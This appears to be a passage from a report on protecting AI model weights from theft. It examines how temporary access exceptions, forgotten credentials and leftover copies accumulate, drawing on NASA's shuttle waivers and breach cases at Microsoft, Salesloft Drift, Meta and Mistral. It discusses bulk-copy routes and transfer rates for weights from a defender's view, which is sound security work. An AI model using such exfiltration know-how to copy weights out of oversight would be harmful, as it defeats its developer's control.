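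Thiergart and colleagues consider an internal network insufficiently safe even without outside connections, so they put the systems that directly use the weights in separate enclaves within it and physically limit how much data can leave each one. Anyone who needs to move more must use encrypted physical media. This is still fast, since a 20 TB disk on a one-day journey averages 231 megabytes a second. Unlike a permanent link, the route has the advantage of being open only while somebody carries the disk, but the disk still holds a copy of the weights after it arrives. They accept that the rule may make training across several sites infeasible, and they leave open whether long-distance connections could ever be secure enough to replace the disks. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also suggests limiting internal transfers as well as uploads.

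Logging helps when someone can act on an alert before the copying is finished. If a security team takes a month to respond, at most 288 MB can leave through the capped exit, but the 10-gigabit link could carry out more than four copies of the model in an hour. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* pairs monitoring with rapid revocation of access, which would probably have to be automatic on a link this fast. The log is still useful afterwards for working out what was taken.

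A forgotten transfer account is in one respect easy to monitor, because it should be idle and any use of it deserves an alert. But if the team keeps using the account for other models, a theft looks much like another migration. Thiergart and colleagues want the physical limit on each enclave to prevent theft even if other security measures fail, which would include monitoring that misses the theft.

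An account's obscurity offers some protection, since Nevo and colleagues agree that finding alternative ways in takes a systematic search and a fair amount of time. That probably deters amateurs, and the experts gave them no more than a 20 percent chance of succeeding. Obscurity is much weaker against the engineer who created the account, or a colleague who has read the migration notes. State agencies can search for months, and a path with no end date gives them the time. The security team may also have forgotten the account, in which case its obscurity helps an attacker go unnoticed.

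The last common defence is that the old model is obsolete. This holds once the developer has published the weights, because securing particular copies of a public model has no further value (RAND, 2024). It may also hold if equally capable models are freely available. But a newer model doesn't make the old one less capable. If the developer restricted the weights because the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, that reason remains until people can easily get the same help elsewhere.

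Access to an old model can expose newer ones, even if the old model is now worthless. Storage permissions often apply to a whole bucket, so an account that can read last year's model can also read whatever the team stores there next. Deleting the old file does not remove that access.

### Revoking access and removing copies

A storage system checks permission when someone asks to read a file, so revoking a grant affects only future requests. A copy the person has already saved elsewhere is unaffected because it is a separate file with its own access rules.

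The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a related distinction in a passage that Thiergart and colleagues quote. Information flow control governs where information can travel, "in contrast to who is allowed to access the information". Permission to read the weights only determines who has access, so a reader can still save them elsewhere unless another control prevents it.

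Suppose an engineer gets permission on Monday to read a checkpoint for 48 hours, and saves a copy on a test machine. On Wednesday her permission ends and she loses access to the original, but she can still open the copy with her normal rights on the test machine. So can every colleague who uses that machine, perhaps a dozen people, even though the approval didn't include them.

Each way of cleaning up leaves something different behind:

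| Action | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the engineer's permission | Her future reading of the original | Every copy she made, with its own access rules |
| Delete the copies | Use of those files | Her permission, with which she can make more |
| Close the fast connection | Rapid transfer by that route | The copies, the accounts and any other routes |
| Destroy the decryption key | Use of every copy that needs that key | Copies saved unencrypted or under another key |

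Destroying the key is the only one of these actions that also disables copies nobody has found. It is practical for a retired model whose copies all use the same key. For a model in use, the developer would first have to re-encrypt the working copies with a new key. The method fails if engineers have saved a decrypted version for convenience.

Copies of copies are harder to control. A nightly backup may duplicate everything on the engineer's test machine, and a colleague may make a 4-bit version of the checkpoint for a quick experiment. The original approval named one engineer, one checkpoint and an end date. But the backup system applies its own retention period, and the colleague's copy has no end date because he never asked for an exception. If he shares the 4-bit version with his team, they may not know that anyone needed approval.

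Nevo and colleagues require the same protections for every copy of the weights, wherever it is stored. This applies even at SL2, where they tolerate untracked copies but do not allow the weights to become "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system". An ordinary storage system cannot enforce this by itself, because it applies the rules of the folder or bucket that holds a file and does not record where the contents came from. The developer therefore needs some form of inventory.

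Backups can also preserve a copy past the exception's end date. If the company keeps each nightly backup for 90 days, a copy left on the test machine for one night remains recoverable for about three months after the engineer deletes it. If the approval requires deletion within 48 hours, the company can meet that deadline only by excluding the test machine from the backups or deleting the weights from them too.

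## Why exceptions outlast their reasons

Most exceptions stay open without anyone deciding that they should. When the job that needed the access ends, nobody has a pressing reason to withdraw it, and after a few months withdrawing it is harder than it would have been on the first day. AI developers don't publish how long their exceptions last, so the evidence comes from company IT departments, hospitals and the US space shuttle programme.

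### How a few forgotten exceptions add up

Under Little's law in queueing theory, the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays, or L = λW. If a developer approves four exceptions a month (λ = 4) and each lasts half a month (W = 0.5), about two are open at any time. The law holds even if requests come in bunches and individual lifetimes vary, as long as both averages are stable in the long run.

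They don't settle down if staff never close some of the exceptions. Suppose they forget one in ten. The forgotten exceptions keep getting older, so the average lifetime keeps rising, and so does the number open. It is then easier to count the two kinds separately. If p is the share that staff forget and t is the number of months since the developer began granting exceptions, the number open is roughly:

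λ(1 − p)W + λpt

In this example, the number of exceptions still in use stays at 1.8, while the number of forgotten ones grows by 0.4 a month. Forgotten exceptions outnumber those in use within five months, and after two years there are about ten. The inputs are invented, but they make it possible to compare remedies.

| Change | In use | Forgotten, after two years | Total open |
|---|---|---|---|
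| None | 1.8 | 9.6 | 11.4 |
| Engineers finish each job in half the time | 0.9 | 9.6 | 10.5 |
| The developer approves half as many exceptions | 0.9 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Staff forget one in twenty | 1.9 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| Forgotten exceptions close after six months | 1.8 | 2.4 | 4.2 |

Finishing the work faster hardly helps, because most of the open exceptions are for work that has already ended. Approving half as many exceptions helps more, but the total still grows and would reach about 25 after ten years. The total stops growing only in the last row.

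A team in this position could honestly report good results, since staff close nine exceptions in ten, after half a month on average. Yet after two years, about 84 percent of the open exceptions are forgotten ones, with an average age of a year. The forgotten exceptions don't appear in a report on closing times because they have no closing time. To find them, a manager has to count the open exceptions and sort them by age.

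### The space shuttle's waivers

NASA kept a list of space shuttle parts whose failure could be disastrous. When a part did not meet its requirements and engineers could not redesign or replace it, managers could grant a waiver to accept the risk and fly anyway. The shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the list then had 4,222 items in the most serious category, where a failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. Of these, 3,233 had waivers, and NASA had left more than 36 percent of those waivers, or at least 1,160, unreviewed for ten years.

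The later clean-up of NASA's shuttle waivers is better evidence that they outlasted their reasons than their age is, because the reason for a waiver could last as long as the part flew. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005) reported that a two-year review had cut the total from nearly 6,000 to about 500. Reviewers found thousands of waivers for parts that no longer flew, systems that engineers had since redesigned, and procedures that no longer applied. Some were duplicates, and a single type of problem could produce hundreds of waivers, so NASA had failed to revisit fewer than 5,500 separate decisions.

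This was NASA's second clean-up. It had also purged its waivers after the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, and Kelly reported that most of the waivers in place in 2003 had been there since that purge. Columbia's last launch had 1,672 waivers on critical systems, twice as many as Challenger's. That is a net increase of about 50 a year over 17 years, despite the purge. (The board's higher figure must come from a different way of counting.) The model predicts something similar, because a purge removes old exceptions once but doesn't change how many new ones arrive or how many exceptions staff forget.

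A forgotten credential for model weights is more dangerous than an obsolete flight waiver because it still works. A waiver for a part that no longer flies can't cause an accident, and does harm mainly by hiding the waivers that matter. But exceptions to weight access are easier to review, since even four a month make only 48 a year. One person could read them all, so a developer that fails to review them can't blame the volume.

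### Why removing access is unattractive

In July, an engineer finds the service account left over from the migration in the earlier example and wonders whether to delete it. To use invented figures, if deletion has a 5 percent chance of stopping some other job at a cost of $200,000, it costs the company $10,000 on average, once. If leaving the account open adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that someone steals a model worth $100 million, deletion also saves the company an average of $100,000 a year.

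The engineer has different incentives. If deleting the account breaks something, her colleagues can trace the outage to her within minutes, but if it prevents a theft, nobody will ever find out, including her. If she leaves the account alone, she avoids blame for an outage, and if a thief uses it three years later, few people will remember that she considered deleting it.

Her worry about breaking something is reasonable. Researchers studying access control heard about an organisation that showed its users a list of their permissions and rewarded them for giving some up. Users gave up as many as half, then found on the day the changes took effect that they couldn't reach data they needed for their work. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that people may not know which permissions their work depends on. It is even harder to tell which permissions a service account needs, because there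 may be no user to ask.

The person who wants to remove something usually has to prove that removing it is safe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described a similar burden of proof at NASA. Engineers suspected that foam had damaged Columbia's wing during launch, and asked for images of the wing in orbit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove the danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The board thought the managers should have had to prove that the shuttle was safe. Under the same rule, a team that wanted to keep an old exception would have to show that it still needed the access.

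The written record may not help a later reviewer decide when to end an exception. A 1988 review of the space shuttle's waivers, quoted by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, found few consistent criteria for granting or refusing them. The reasons on file for keeping a part as it was seemed "biased toward proving that the design is 'safe'". An approval for weight access has the same problem if it contains only arguments for granting it. The reviewer needs to know which job the access was for and what would show that the job was over.

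It also matters who approves exceptions. The same managers controlled the shuttle's schedule, its costs and the waivers to its technical requirements, and the board concluded that this arrangement was not an effective check. A product team that approves its own exceptions has a similar conflict of interest, because it would have to deal with any outage itself, while the whole company would share the harm from a stolen model.

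### New owners and new users

The engineer who asked for an exception may have moved to another team by the time it should end. Her successor takes over a working system, probably with notes on how to run it, but the notes are less likely to list which accounts were meant to be temporary.

Bondar and Assal's *Security issues should be addressed immediately regardless of who created it* used seven interviews and a survey of 124 people to study how system administrators in North America decide whether to fix vulnerabilities. The remark in the title suggests that at least some administrators would fix a problem even if a predecessor had caused it. But they have to know about the problem first, and a successor who sees an account with a sensible name and no error messages has little reason to suspect one. Administrators also have plenty of other work to do.

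A handover can separate a tool from the people who understand it, as the Columbia investigation showed. Boeing, a NASA contractor, used a program called Crater to predict how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's protective tiles. Tests had validated it for pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. Boeing then moved the work from California to Houston. On the first mission without the California team's direct involvement, an engineer who had used Crater only twice before applied it to a piece of foam about 400 times that size. He had reservations but did not consult the more experienced team. A service account handed to a new team likewise keeps working whether or not that team knows its intended purpose.

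Meanwhile, other jobs may start to use the access. An uncapped connection is convenient for anyone moving large files, and a colleague who finds one may not ask why it exists. If there is a 5 percent chance each month that another job starts to depend on the connection, the chance that at least one does is 3 percent after two weeks, 46 percent after a year and 71 percent after two years.

This changes the engineer's calculation, because the chance of an outage, realistically 5 percent for a month-old account, is 71 percent after two years. On the earlier figures, deleting the account then costs $142,000 on average. Deletion is still worthwhile if the account would otherwise stay open for another year and a half, but it makes sense to find the dependent jobs and move them first. Someone has to find time for that project, whereas closing the account when the migration ended would have taken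 a few minutes.

Even after the original reason for an exception has gone, it is hard to call the access unnecessary, because by then people use the connection for real work that nobody approved it for.

### Why people grant more than the job needs

An engineer trying to get a blocked job running will probably stop adjusting permissions as soon as it works. Suppose the transfer program fails with the message "access denied". The engineer lets the program's account read the storage bucket, but the program fails again because it also needs the decryption key. Seeing the same message, the engineer makes the account an administrator of the whole project, and the program runs. The account can now read every model in the project, although the job needed only one bucket and one key.

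*How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) studied real cases quantitatively and found that the fix introduced a security misconfiguration in 38.1 percent of them. Many of these mistakes came from trial and error. The study identified poor feedback from the software as a basic cause, because administrators could not tell exactly what was blocking them.

The study covers only how such mistakes begin, but there is good reason to expect them to last. If an engineer grants too little access, the job fails and someone complains right away, whereas if he grants too much, everything works. *Multiview*, a later paper, warns that people may notice excess permissions only after an attacker has exploited them. Staff therefore fix missing permissions quickly and leave excess ones in place, so over the years most of the remaining errors are excess access.

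Excess access is also harder to take back. More jobs can come to depend on an administrator account than on permission to read one bucket. A reviewer who wants to reduce that access has to remove permissions by trial and error, and each wrong guess can stop a job. *Multiview* describes software that addresses the problem when access is first granted. The software automatically tests different changes and shows administrators options that grant as little access as possible. *Multiview* reports a trial with 20 participants on five real problems.

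Excess access can also spread when a manager who doesn't know which permissions a new team member needs copies those of a colleague with a similar job. If the colleague still has access from an old exception, two people now have it, but only one of them appears in the approval. Sinclair (2013), in *Access Control In and For the Real World*, called the current practice of access control "dysfunctional at best" after two studies with 52 participants from four companies in finance, software and healthcare. The studies were qualitative, so they are better evidence of how access control goes wrong than of how often it does.

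Findings about ordinary IT departments probably apply fairly directly to model weights, because AI companies often use the same kinds of storage systems and their engineers have the same trouble with unhelpful error messages. The approvers that RAND's SL3 rules require for copying might object to an administrator account, but only if the request says what access the account will get. The engineer may not know that until the program runs.

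It is harder to establish how much excess access cloud customers accumulate. An article from the Internet Society cites an average of 115 vulnerabilities per cloud asset, but that figure doesn't measure how many permissions are no longer needed. The article also describes research on questions that cloud operators asked on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. Those questions probably under-represent forgotten permissions, because people are more likely to ask for help when something fails than when it works with too much access.

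Counting unused permissions would be more direct, but also imperfect. A permission that nobody has used for 90 days may be essential for a yearly task. The count would also miss an old exception that other jobs have started using, because it is in use every day.

### How uneventful months make a risk look normal

An exception that has been open for a year without trouble can start to look safe. In her 1996 book on the Challenger disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described what she called the normalization of deviance, in which people accept a departure from their own standards so often that they stop seeing it as one.

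The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found this process in the history of both shuttle accidents. The shuttle's design did not allow for foam striking the vehicle, or for hot gas eroding the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets. When these things first happened, engineers analysed the damage, decided the shuttle could tolerate it, and let flights continue. That decision became a precedent, and engineers took later incidents as evidence that the design was behaving as expected. Each time worse damage caused no disaster, they widened the range of damage they considered normal.

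NASA also changed the problems' official labels. It had classified earlier losses of foam from the same part of the fuel tank as in-flight anomalies, but when a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, managers gave that loss a lower status. In the month before Challenger's last launch, NASA marked the O-ring problem as closed in its reporting system.

An exception could become permanent through routine extensions. A manager thinks hard before letting an engineer read a checkpoint for the first time. When someone asks to extend the access, the manager can point out that nothing went wrong. A year later, the engineer's account might appear in a diagram of the normal system, and new staff wouldn't know that its access was granted as an exception.

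A record without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000) reviewed the programme after a pin came loose and ruptured an engine nozzle on a 1999 flight. Technicians had used such pins to plug damaged engine injectors. Pins had come loose 19 times before without rupturing a nozzle, and the team found that this record had encouraged people to accept the risk. But the record could not rule out even a 15 percent chance of rupture each time, because at that rate 19 harmless incidents in a row would still happen about once in twenty.

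The same calculation applies to an exception. At the same level of confidence, two years without a theft can't rule out a 12 percent chance of theft every month. There are good reasons to think the risk is much lower, such as how few people know about the account. But those reasons were just as good on the first day, and the two years without a theft have added little to them.

Theft of weights is also harder to detect than damage to a space shuttle, so months without a known theft may not have been free of theft. Engineers could inspect a shuttle after landing and see damaged tiles or seals, but a copied model shows no damage. If the security team would notice only half of all thefts, two years without a known theft can't rule out a 23 percent chance of theft each month.

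### The objection from hindsight

A critic can say that this theory would fit every disaster in hindsight without helping anyone predict the next one. After an accident, investigators find a problem that people had tolerated and conclude that those people had come to see it as normal. But most organisations tolerate some departures from their rules, and nobody investigates the ones that never lead to an accident.

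The Columbia Accident Investigation Board accepted part of this. The physicist Richard Feynman had compared launching shuttles with known problems to Russian roulette, and the board replied that the comparison was possible only in hindsight. Managers judged one launch at a time, and each decision seemed correct by itself. NASA also grounded the shuttle over other problems, including wiring faults, sometimes for months, so repeated exposure to a fault did not always make it seem acceptable. According to the board, NASA treated those faults differently because they were clearly connected to losing the shuttle, while foam damage looked like a maintenance problem. That is plausible, but the board already knew which judgement had been wrong. It also drew on Vaughan's work, so its report isn't an independent test of her theory.

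In March 2000, almost three years before the loss of Columbia, the NASA team warned of "success-engendered safety optimism" and reported deficiencies in how the programme tracked problems and waivers. This is evidence that people can recognise the pattern in advance. It is weaker evidence that they can tell which tolerated problem will cause the next accident, because the team's main examples were engine pins and damaged wires, but the danger to Columbia came from foam.

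A security team can check today whether an account can still read the weights and reach an uncapped connection, so it doesn't need the theory to predict which forgotten account a thief will use. It only needs the theory to explain why people don't check. A developer could test that explanation without waiting for a theft by asking managers to rate the risk of each exception when they approve it and again six months later. If the ratings fall although the access and its safeguards are the same, the managers are probably treating the lack of trouble as evidence of safety.

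### When exceptions become routine

Forgotten exceptions also accumulate faster when more exceptions are made. Hospitals provide evidence of how often this happens, because many let staff override the normal limits on patient records when care requires it. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital whose records system relied heavily on such overrides. They found that staff used them too often and too widely for them to be considered exceptions.

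Frequent use of exceptions makes them harder to check. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* used a simulation to estimate how much work it would take to audit overrides at a large hospital. A complete audit was unfeasible, and checking even a few percent of the entries would be a very large job. Reviewers who have no time to examine each exception are less likely to notice the ones that should have ended, so a high rate of requests can also make exceptions last longer on average.

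Hospital logs record how often staff use an override, so they are of little use for measuring how long unused access stays open. The reasons for the overrides also differ. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) describes care as highly dynamic and often unpredictable, and a doctor may need a record within minutes. Debugging a live fault is somewhat similar, but a developer can plan a migration weeks ahead and agree in advance when the access will end. A developer also has far fewer exceptions to audit, unless its normal interface is so restrictive that staff need exceptions for everyday work. Its reviewers could then spend most of their time on routine requests, as the hospital's do.

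It is not yet clear whether AI agents that do engineering work increase the number of requests, because developers don't publish how many requests people or agents make. A security team could find out for its own systems by recording whether each grant is for a person or an agent, then comparing how many of each are still open after six months. If agents doubled approvals in the earlier example to eight a month, and staff still forgot one in ten, about 19 exceptions would be forgotten after two years instead of ten. To keep the total at about ten, staff could forget only one in 20.

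## Cases in which temporary access or forgotten copies stayed open

Public reports of access that stayed open after it was needed mostly concern ordinary company systems, such as cloud storage and email. They are useful because investigators published dates and causes, which AI developers have not done for their own exceptions. Two leaks involved model weights, but in both the developer had given the files to outsiders.

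### A download link that Microsoft extended to 2051

In July 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft published some image-recognition models through GitHub, a site for sharing code. The GitHub page included a download link to the model files, which were in a storage account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which lets anyone who has the link use the storage without logging in. The token's creator chooses which files it covers, what people may do with them and when it expires.

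This token covered the whole account, which also held 38 TB of private data, according to *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the disclosure by Wiz, the security company that found the problem. The private data included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Anyone with the link could also delete or overwrite files, including the models the public was downloading.

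The token was originally set to expire on 5 October 2021. On 6 October, somebody extended it to 6 October 2051. Neither Wiz nor Microsoft explains why, but the timing suggests that the downloads had stopped working and somebody wanted to restore them. The expiry date is part of the signed link, so whoever changed it had to generate a new link and could have reduced the token's scope at the same time, but didn't.

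Wiz found the link while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage and reported it on 22 June 2023. Microsoft revoked the token two days later. By then the link had been public for almost three years, and nearly 60 percent of that time was after the original expiry date.

In its own account, Microsoft (2023) confirms the excessive permissions and the dates of the report and the revocation. It says its scanner had already detected this link, but the company had wrongly recorded the finding as a false positive. It also says the two workstations had belonged to former employees. Their backups were therefore forgotten copies, still in the account after both people had left. Microsoft found that the exposure had put no customer data at risk.

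An administrator who inspected the account would have seen private storage. A user's own browser creates this type of token and Azure keeps no record of it, so Wiz warns that administrators cannot know that one exists. To cancel a token, they have to replace the account key that signed it, which also cancels every other token signed with that key. A team that doesn't know what else depends on the key has a good reason not to replace it.

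Microsoft recommends that SAS links last an hour or less, which is still long enough to copy a large model over a fast connection. That limit suits a transfer between two machines, but a public download page has to work for years. Wiz's advice to keep a separate storage account for external sharing fits this case better, because the link could then have stayed open without exposing anything private.

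Wiz sells software that looks for such tokens, so it benefits if companies worry about them. Its co-founder Ami Luttwak told The Record, a security news site, that cases like this are increasingly hard to monitor because so many teams handle and share massive amounts of data. The dates in this case support only the narrower claim that the access expired on schedule and that a single person could apparently restore it the next day for 30 years.

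### A signing key kept past its retirement date

In May and June 2023, the hacking group Storm-0558 broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group, which investigators link to the Chinese government, downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It had obtained one of the secret keys Microsoft used to sign login tokens, which prove who a user is. With the key, the group could make valid tokens of its own.

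The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. The key still worked 27 months after that date, and a separate flaw let it open organisations' mailboxes as well as consumers'.

Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand, and not often. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to this manual process, it stopped replacing them, which helped keep the old key in use. Microsoft intended to automate the process, as it already had for its business login system, but had not done so before the intrusion. It also had no alert to tell the responsible teams that a key was getting old. Microsoft's choice was much like that of the engineer who finds a leftover service account, since replacing keys had caused an outage and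 keeping an old one had caused no visible harm.

The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security team had written a rule that raised an alert on suspicious patterns of mailbox access, using a log that Microsoft provided only with a premium service. The rule had produced false alarms before, and the new alerts could have come from normal activity, but the team investigated them and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

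Microsoft then invalidated the key and saw the group turn almost immediately to phishing (sending deceptive messages to obtain access), which suggests the key had stopped working for them. Revocation works well against a stolen key because the key is useful only while Microsoft's systems accept it. But revocation had no effect on the emails the group had already downloaded, and it would have none on a downloaded model.

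Microsoft could not establish how or when the group got the key, so it is harder to know whether retiring it on time would have prevented the intrusion. The company suspects a connection with an earlier intrusion into its corporate network, between April and August 2021, but has produced no specific evidence. If the group took the key then, it took one that Microsoft should already have retired. But a group able to steal the old key might also have been able to steal its replacement.

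In September 2023, Microsoft wrote that the group had most likely found the stolen key in a crash dump, a type of memory file that can also contain model weights. It later found no evidence of a dump containing the key. Microsoft told the board in November that its statement was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024. Crash dumps may still be a risk for weights, but this theft is not a documented example.

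### A test application with access to company mail

Another intrusion at Microsoft began in November 2023, according to the technology news site TechTarget. The attackers, whom the US and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, guessed the password of an old test account that did not require a second proof of identity. They then took over an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment and used it to get into company mailboxes, including those of some senior leaders.

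Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024, six to ten weeks after it began, and traced it through logs of mail access. It calls both the account and the application "legacy", so the access had probably stayed open after it was needed. Microsoft does not explain why a test application needed such broad access or when the testing ended, so nobody outside the company can tell how long the access remained open unnecessarily.

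Microsoft wrote that if the same team set up the test environment today, mandatory policy would require a second proof of identity. Evidently the policy had not reached an environment that was already running. Similarly, after an AI developer introduces mediated access, new projects could use the narrow interface while an old test machine keeps reading weights directly from the storage bucket.

Requiring a second proof of identity might have kept the attackers out of the test account. Removing the application's access would have limited what they could do once they had guessed the password. Microsoft advises other companies to audit the privileges of all their accounts and applications, and to look more closely at any that belong to identities no longer in use. An audit that included test systems would have had a good chance of finding this application.

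The attackers also used their access to create more applications and a new user account. After that, closing the first account would not have shut them out. A leftover grant is especially dangerous if it lets its holder approve other grants, because the original's end date does not apply to the new ones.

### Tokens held by a partner

Drift is an AI chatbot for company websites, owned by the software company Salesloft. Many companies that use Drift connect it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift then holds a token that gives it continuing access. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a report for Google by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), describes how attackers used stolen tokens to export large amounts of data from these records between 8 and 18 August 2025. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially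 affected organisations.

The attackers mainly wanted more credentials. They searched the records they exported for passwords and for keys to other services, including AWS. A partner that has never had access to an AI developer's weights could expose the developer in the same way, for example if an engineer once pasted a storage key into a support request.

Salesloft confirmed that the attackers had been inside its development platform between March and June and had stolen the tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client note from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte. If the theft happened in those months, the tokens still worked at least five weeks later. The attackers also took refresh tokens, which software uses to get new access tokens without asking a person, so making access tokens expire quickly offers little protection while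 the refresh tokens still work.

None of these reports describes a token that had outlived its purpose. Many customers were presumably still using Drift, and an ordinary review would have left the connection in place. Customers who had stopped using Drift could have reduced their exposure by disconnecting it, and the others could have let it read fewer records. But customers could not control how Salesloft stored the tokens, just as a model's developer cannot log in to a cloud partner's account to check on a copy stored there.

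On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two services but did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Salesloft also indicated at first that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attackers had used tokens for another connection to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. A company could act on that advice quickly only if it already knew what Drift could reach.

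### Two models that leaked from their recipients

Fortune (2023) reported that Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers and government organisations in early 2023. The model leaked one week after Meta began taking requests. James Vincent reported in *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (The Verge, 2023) that a link letting anyone download the model appeared online on 3 March. Meta said it would continue its open research practices.

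Expiry and review would hardly have helped in this case, because the model leaked in only a week. Meta could choose who received the files but could not control what they did with them. The risk also grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each of 100 recipients had a hypothetical 1 percent chance of leaking the model, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 63 percent.

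In January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model made by the French developer Mistral to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An anonymous user posted a link on the forum 4chan the same day. The Decoder reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the model was his company's. Mensch wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of "an old model". Mistral had made the model to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

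Mensch did not say when the customer had received the model, whether the early access was over or whether Mistral had asked for the files back, so it is unclear whether the leaked copy was forgotten or in daily use. The files were still online when the news site VentureBeat covered the leak, according to an excerpt on Slashdot. The watermark might help Mistral identify the customer responsible, but it could not prevent anyone from using the model.

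The model still had value despite its age. The Decoder reported that in most early tests by users, it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest openly released model. In some, it beat Mistral Medium, which the company had not released. These tests were informal, but they are a reason for caution when a developer argues that a leftover copy is too old to matter.

The compression also made the model easier to move. Its name, miqu-1-70b, indicates about 70 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight, a common choice, the files would be about 35 GB, which an ordinary 100-megabit connection can send in 47 minutes. Sending them through a connection capped at RAND's 400 KB an hour would take about ten years, but a cap on Mistral's own servers doesn't help once a customer has the files. Mistral could have prevented this leak by running the model itself and giving the customer only its output. A deadline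 for deletion would have been weaker protection, because every employee of the customer would have to obey it.

### How close the cases come to a standing bulk-copy path

A permanent way to copy model weights in bulk requires a copy of the weights, a credential to access it, a fast transfer route, and no enforced end to that access. The six cases contain different parts of this combination.

| Case | Protected weights involved | What gave access | What should have ended it |
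|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's download link | None reported | A token in a public link | An expiry date, which somebody moved by 30 years |
| Microsoft's signing key | None, the target was email | A key from 2016 | Retirement in March 2021, which did not happen |
| Microsoft's test application | None, the target was email | Old permissions | No end date reported |
| Drift tokens | None, the target was business records | Tokens held by a partner | No end date reported |
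| LLaMA | Yes | Files given to approved recipients | No end date reported |
| Mistral's early-access model | Yes | Files given to a customer | No end date reported |

Of these cases, Microsoft's download link came closest to exposing restricted weights. If its researchers had kept an unreleased checkpoint in the same storage account, anyone who found the link could have copied that checkpoint for almost three years. The models known to be there were already public, so the exposure was serious for other reasons.

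None of the six cases involved an engineer's forgotten exception exposing weights that the developer otherwise kept behind a narrow interface. This possibility is an inference from cases about credentials, cases about copies and what is known about how developers store their models. Some direct evidence on storage comes from 2024, when Nevo and colleagues gave AI developers a list of urgent priorities that included moving all copies of the weights to a limited number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. They wrote that frontier developers had not yet fully implemented the measures on the list, most of which a developer could complete in about a year. Some developers may have done so since.

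### Why leaks and thefts give different counts

As of December 2025, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Yet RAND wrote in 2024 that one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked in at least one known case, "and arguably two", citing news reports about LLaMA and the Mistral model.

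Both statements can be true because weights can leak without being stolen. In an ordinary theft, someone takes weights from a system meant to keep intruders out. Mistral's customer already had the files legitimately, and the person who leaked LLaMA probably did too, or got them from someone who did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also makes its statement in a discussion of closed models, whereas Meta was already sending LLaMA's weights to outside researchers. Counting any unauthorised sharing as theft would give a different total. The result for the developer is much the same either way, because strangers have the model and nobody can take it back.

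The theft of a model may never be confirmed or publicly documented, because the thief can run it on other machines, where the developer may not see any suspicious use. Microsoft learned that someone had its signing key only because the attackers had to use it on Microsoft's own systems, where a customer noticed. Logs may also be deleted before investigators need them. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the 2023 email intrusion might have started earlier than Microsoft had published, because Microsoft's estimate relied on logs normally kept for 30 days.

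Several thefts can therefore happen without any becoming public. If developers detected and disclosed half of all weight thefts, the chance that four in a row all stayed unknown would be about 6 percent. If they detected and disclosed only one in five, the chance would be about the same for 13 thefts in a row. Nobody knows the real rate. The precautions are also partly hidden, because some developers have made no public commitments about security.

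### Which breaches become public

Known breaches are a biased sample of all breaches. Wiz was able to find Microsoft's link with a scan because the link was on the public internet. The State Department found the email intrusion because it had paid for an extra log and written its own alert. The leaked models became known because people posted them on public websites. A forgotten service account inside a company's network may never be discovered in any of these ways, especially if an attacker uses it only once.

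Three of the six cases happened at Microsoft, partly because it is a large target, its breaches attract investigators, and it publishes accounts of them. Its security also played a part. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked, and judged Microsoft's security culture inadequate. An AI developer might manage old credentials better or worse than Microsoft did, and these cases don't show which.

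The six cases also can't show how often forgotten access leads to harm, because they don't include the old tokens, accounts and copies that stayed open at other companies without anyone misusing them. They don't prove how well a control would have worked either. In hindsight, removing one application's access would have limited an intrusion, but a reviewer before the intrusion might have had thousands of applications to check and no reason to suspect that one.

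A developer could collect better evidence from its own systems. Whenever staff close a leftover grant, they could record when the original job ended, whether anyone used the access afterwards, and whether they found it through a scheduled check, an alert or chance. If several developers published the totals, outsiders could estimate how long such access usually lasts without waiting for another breach.

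## Keeping an inventory of weight copies

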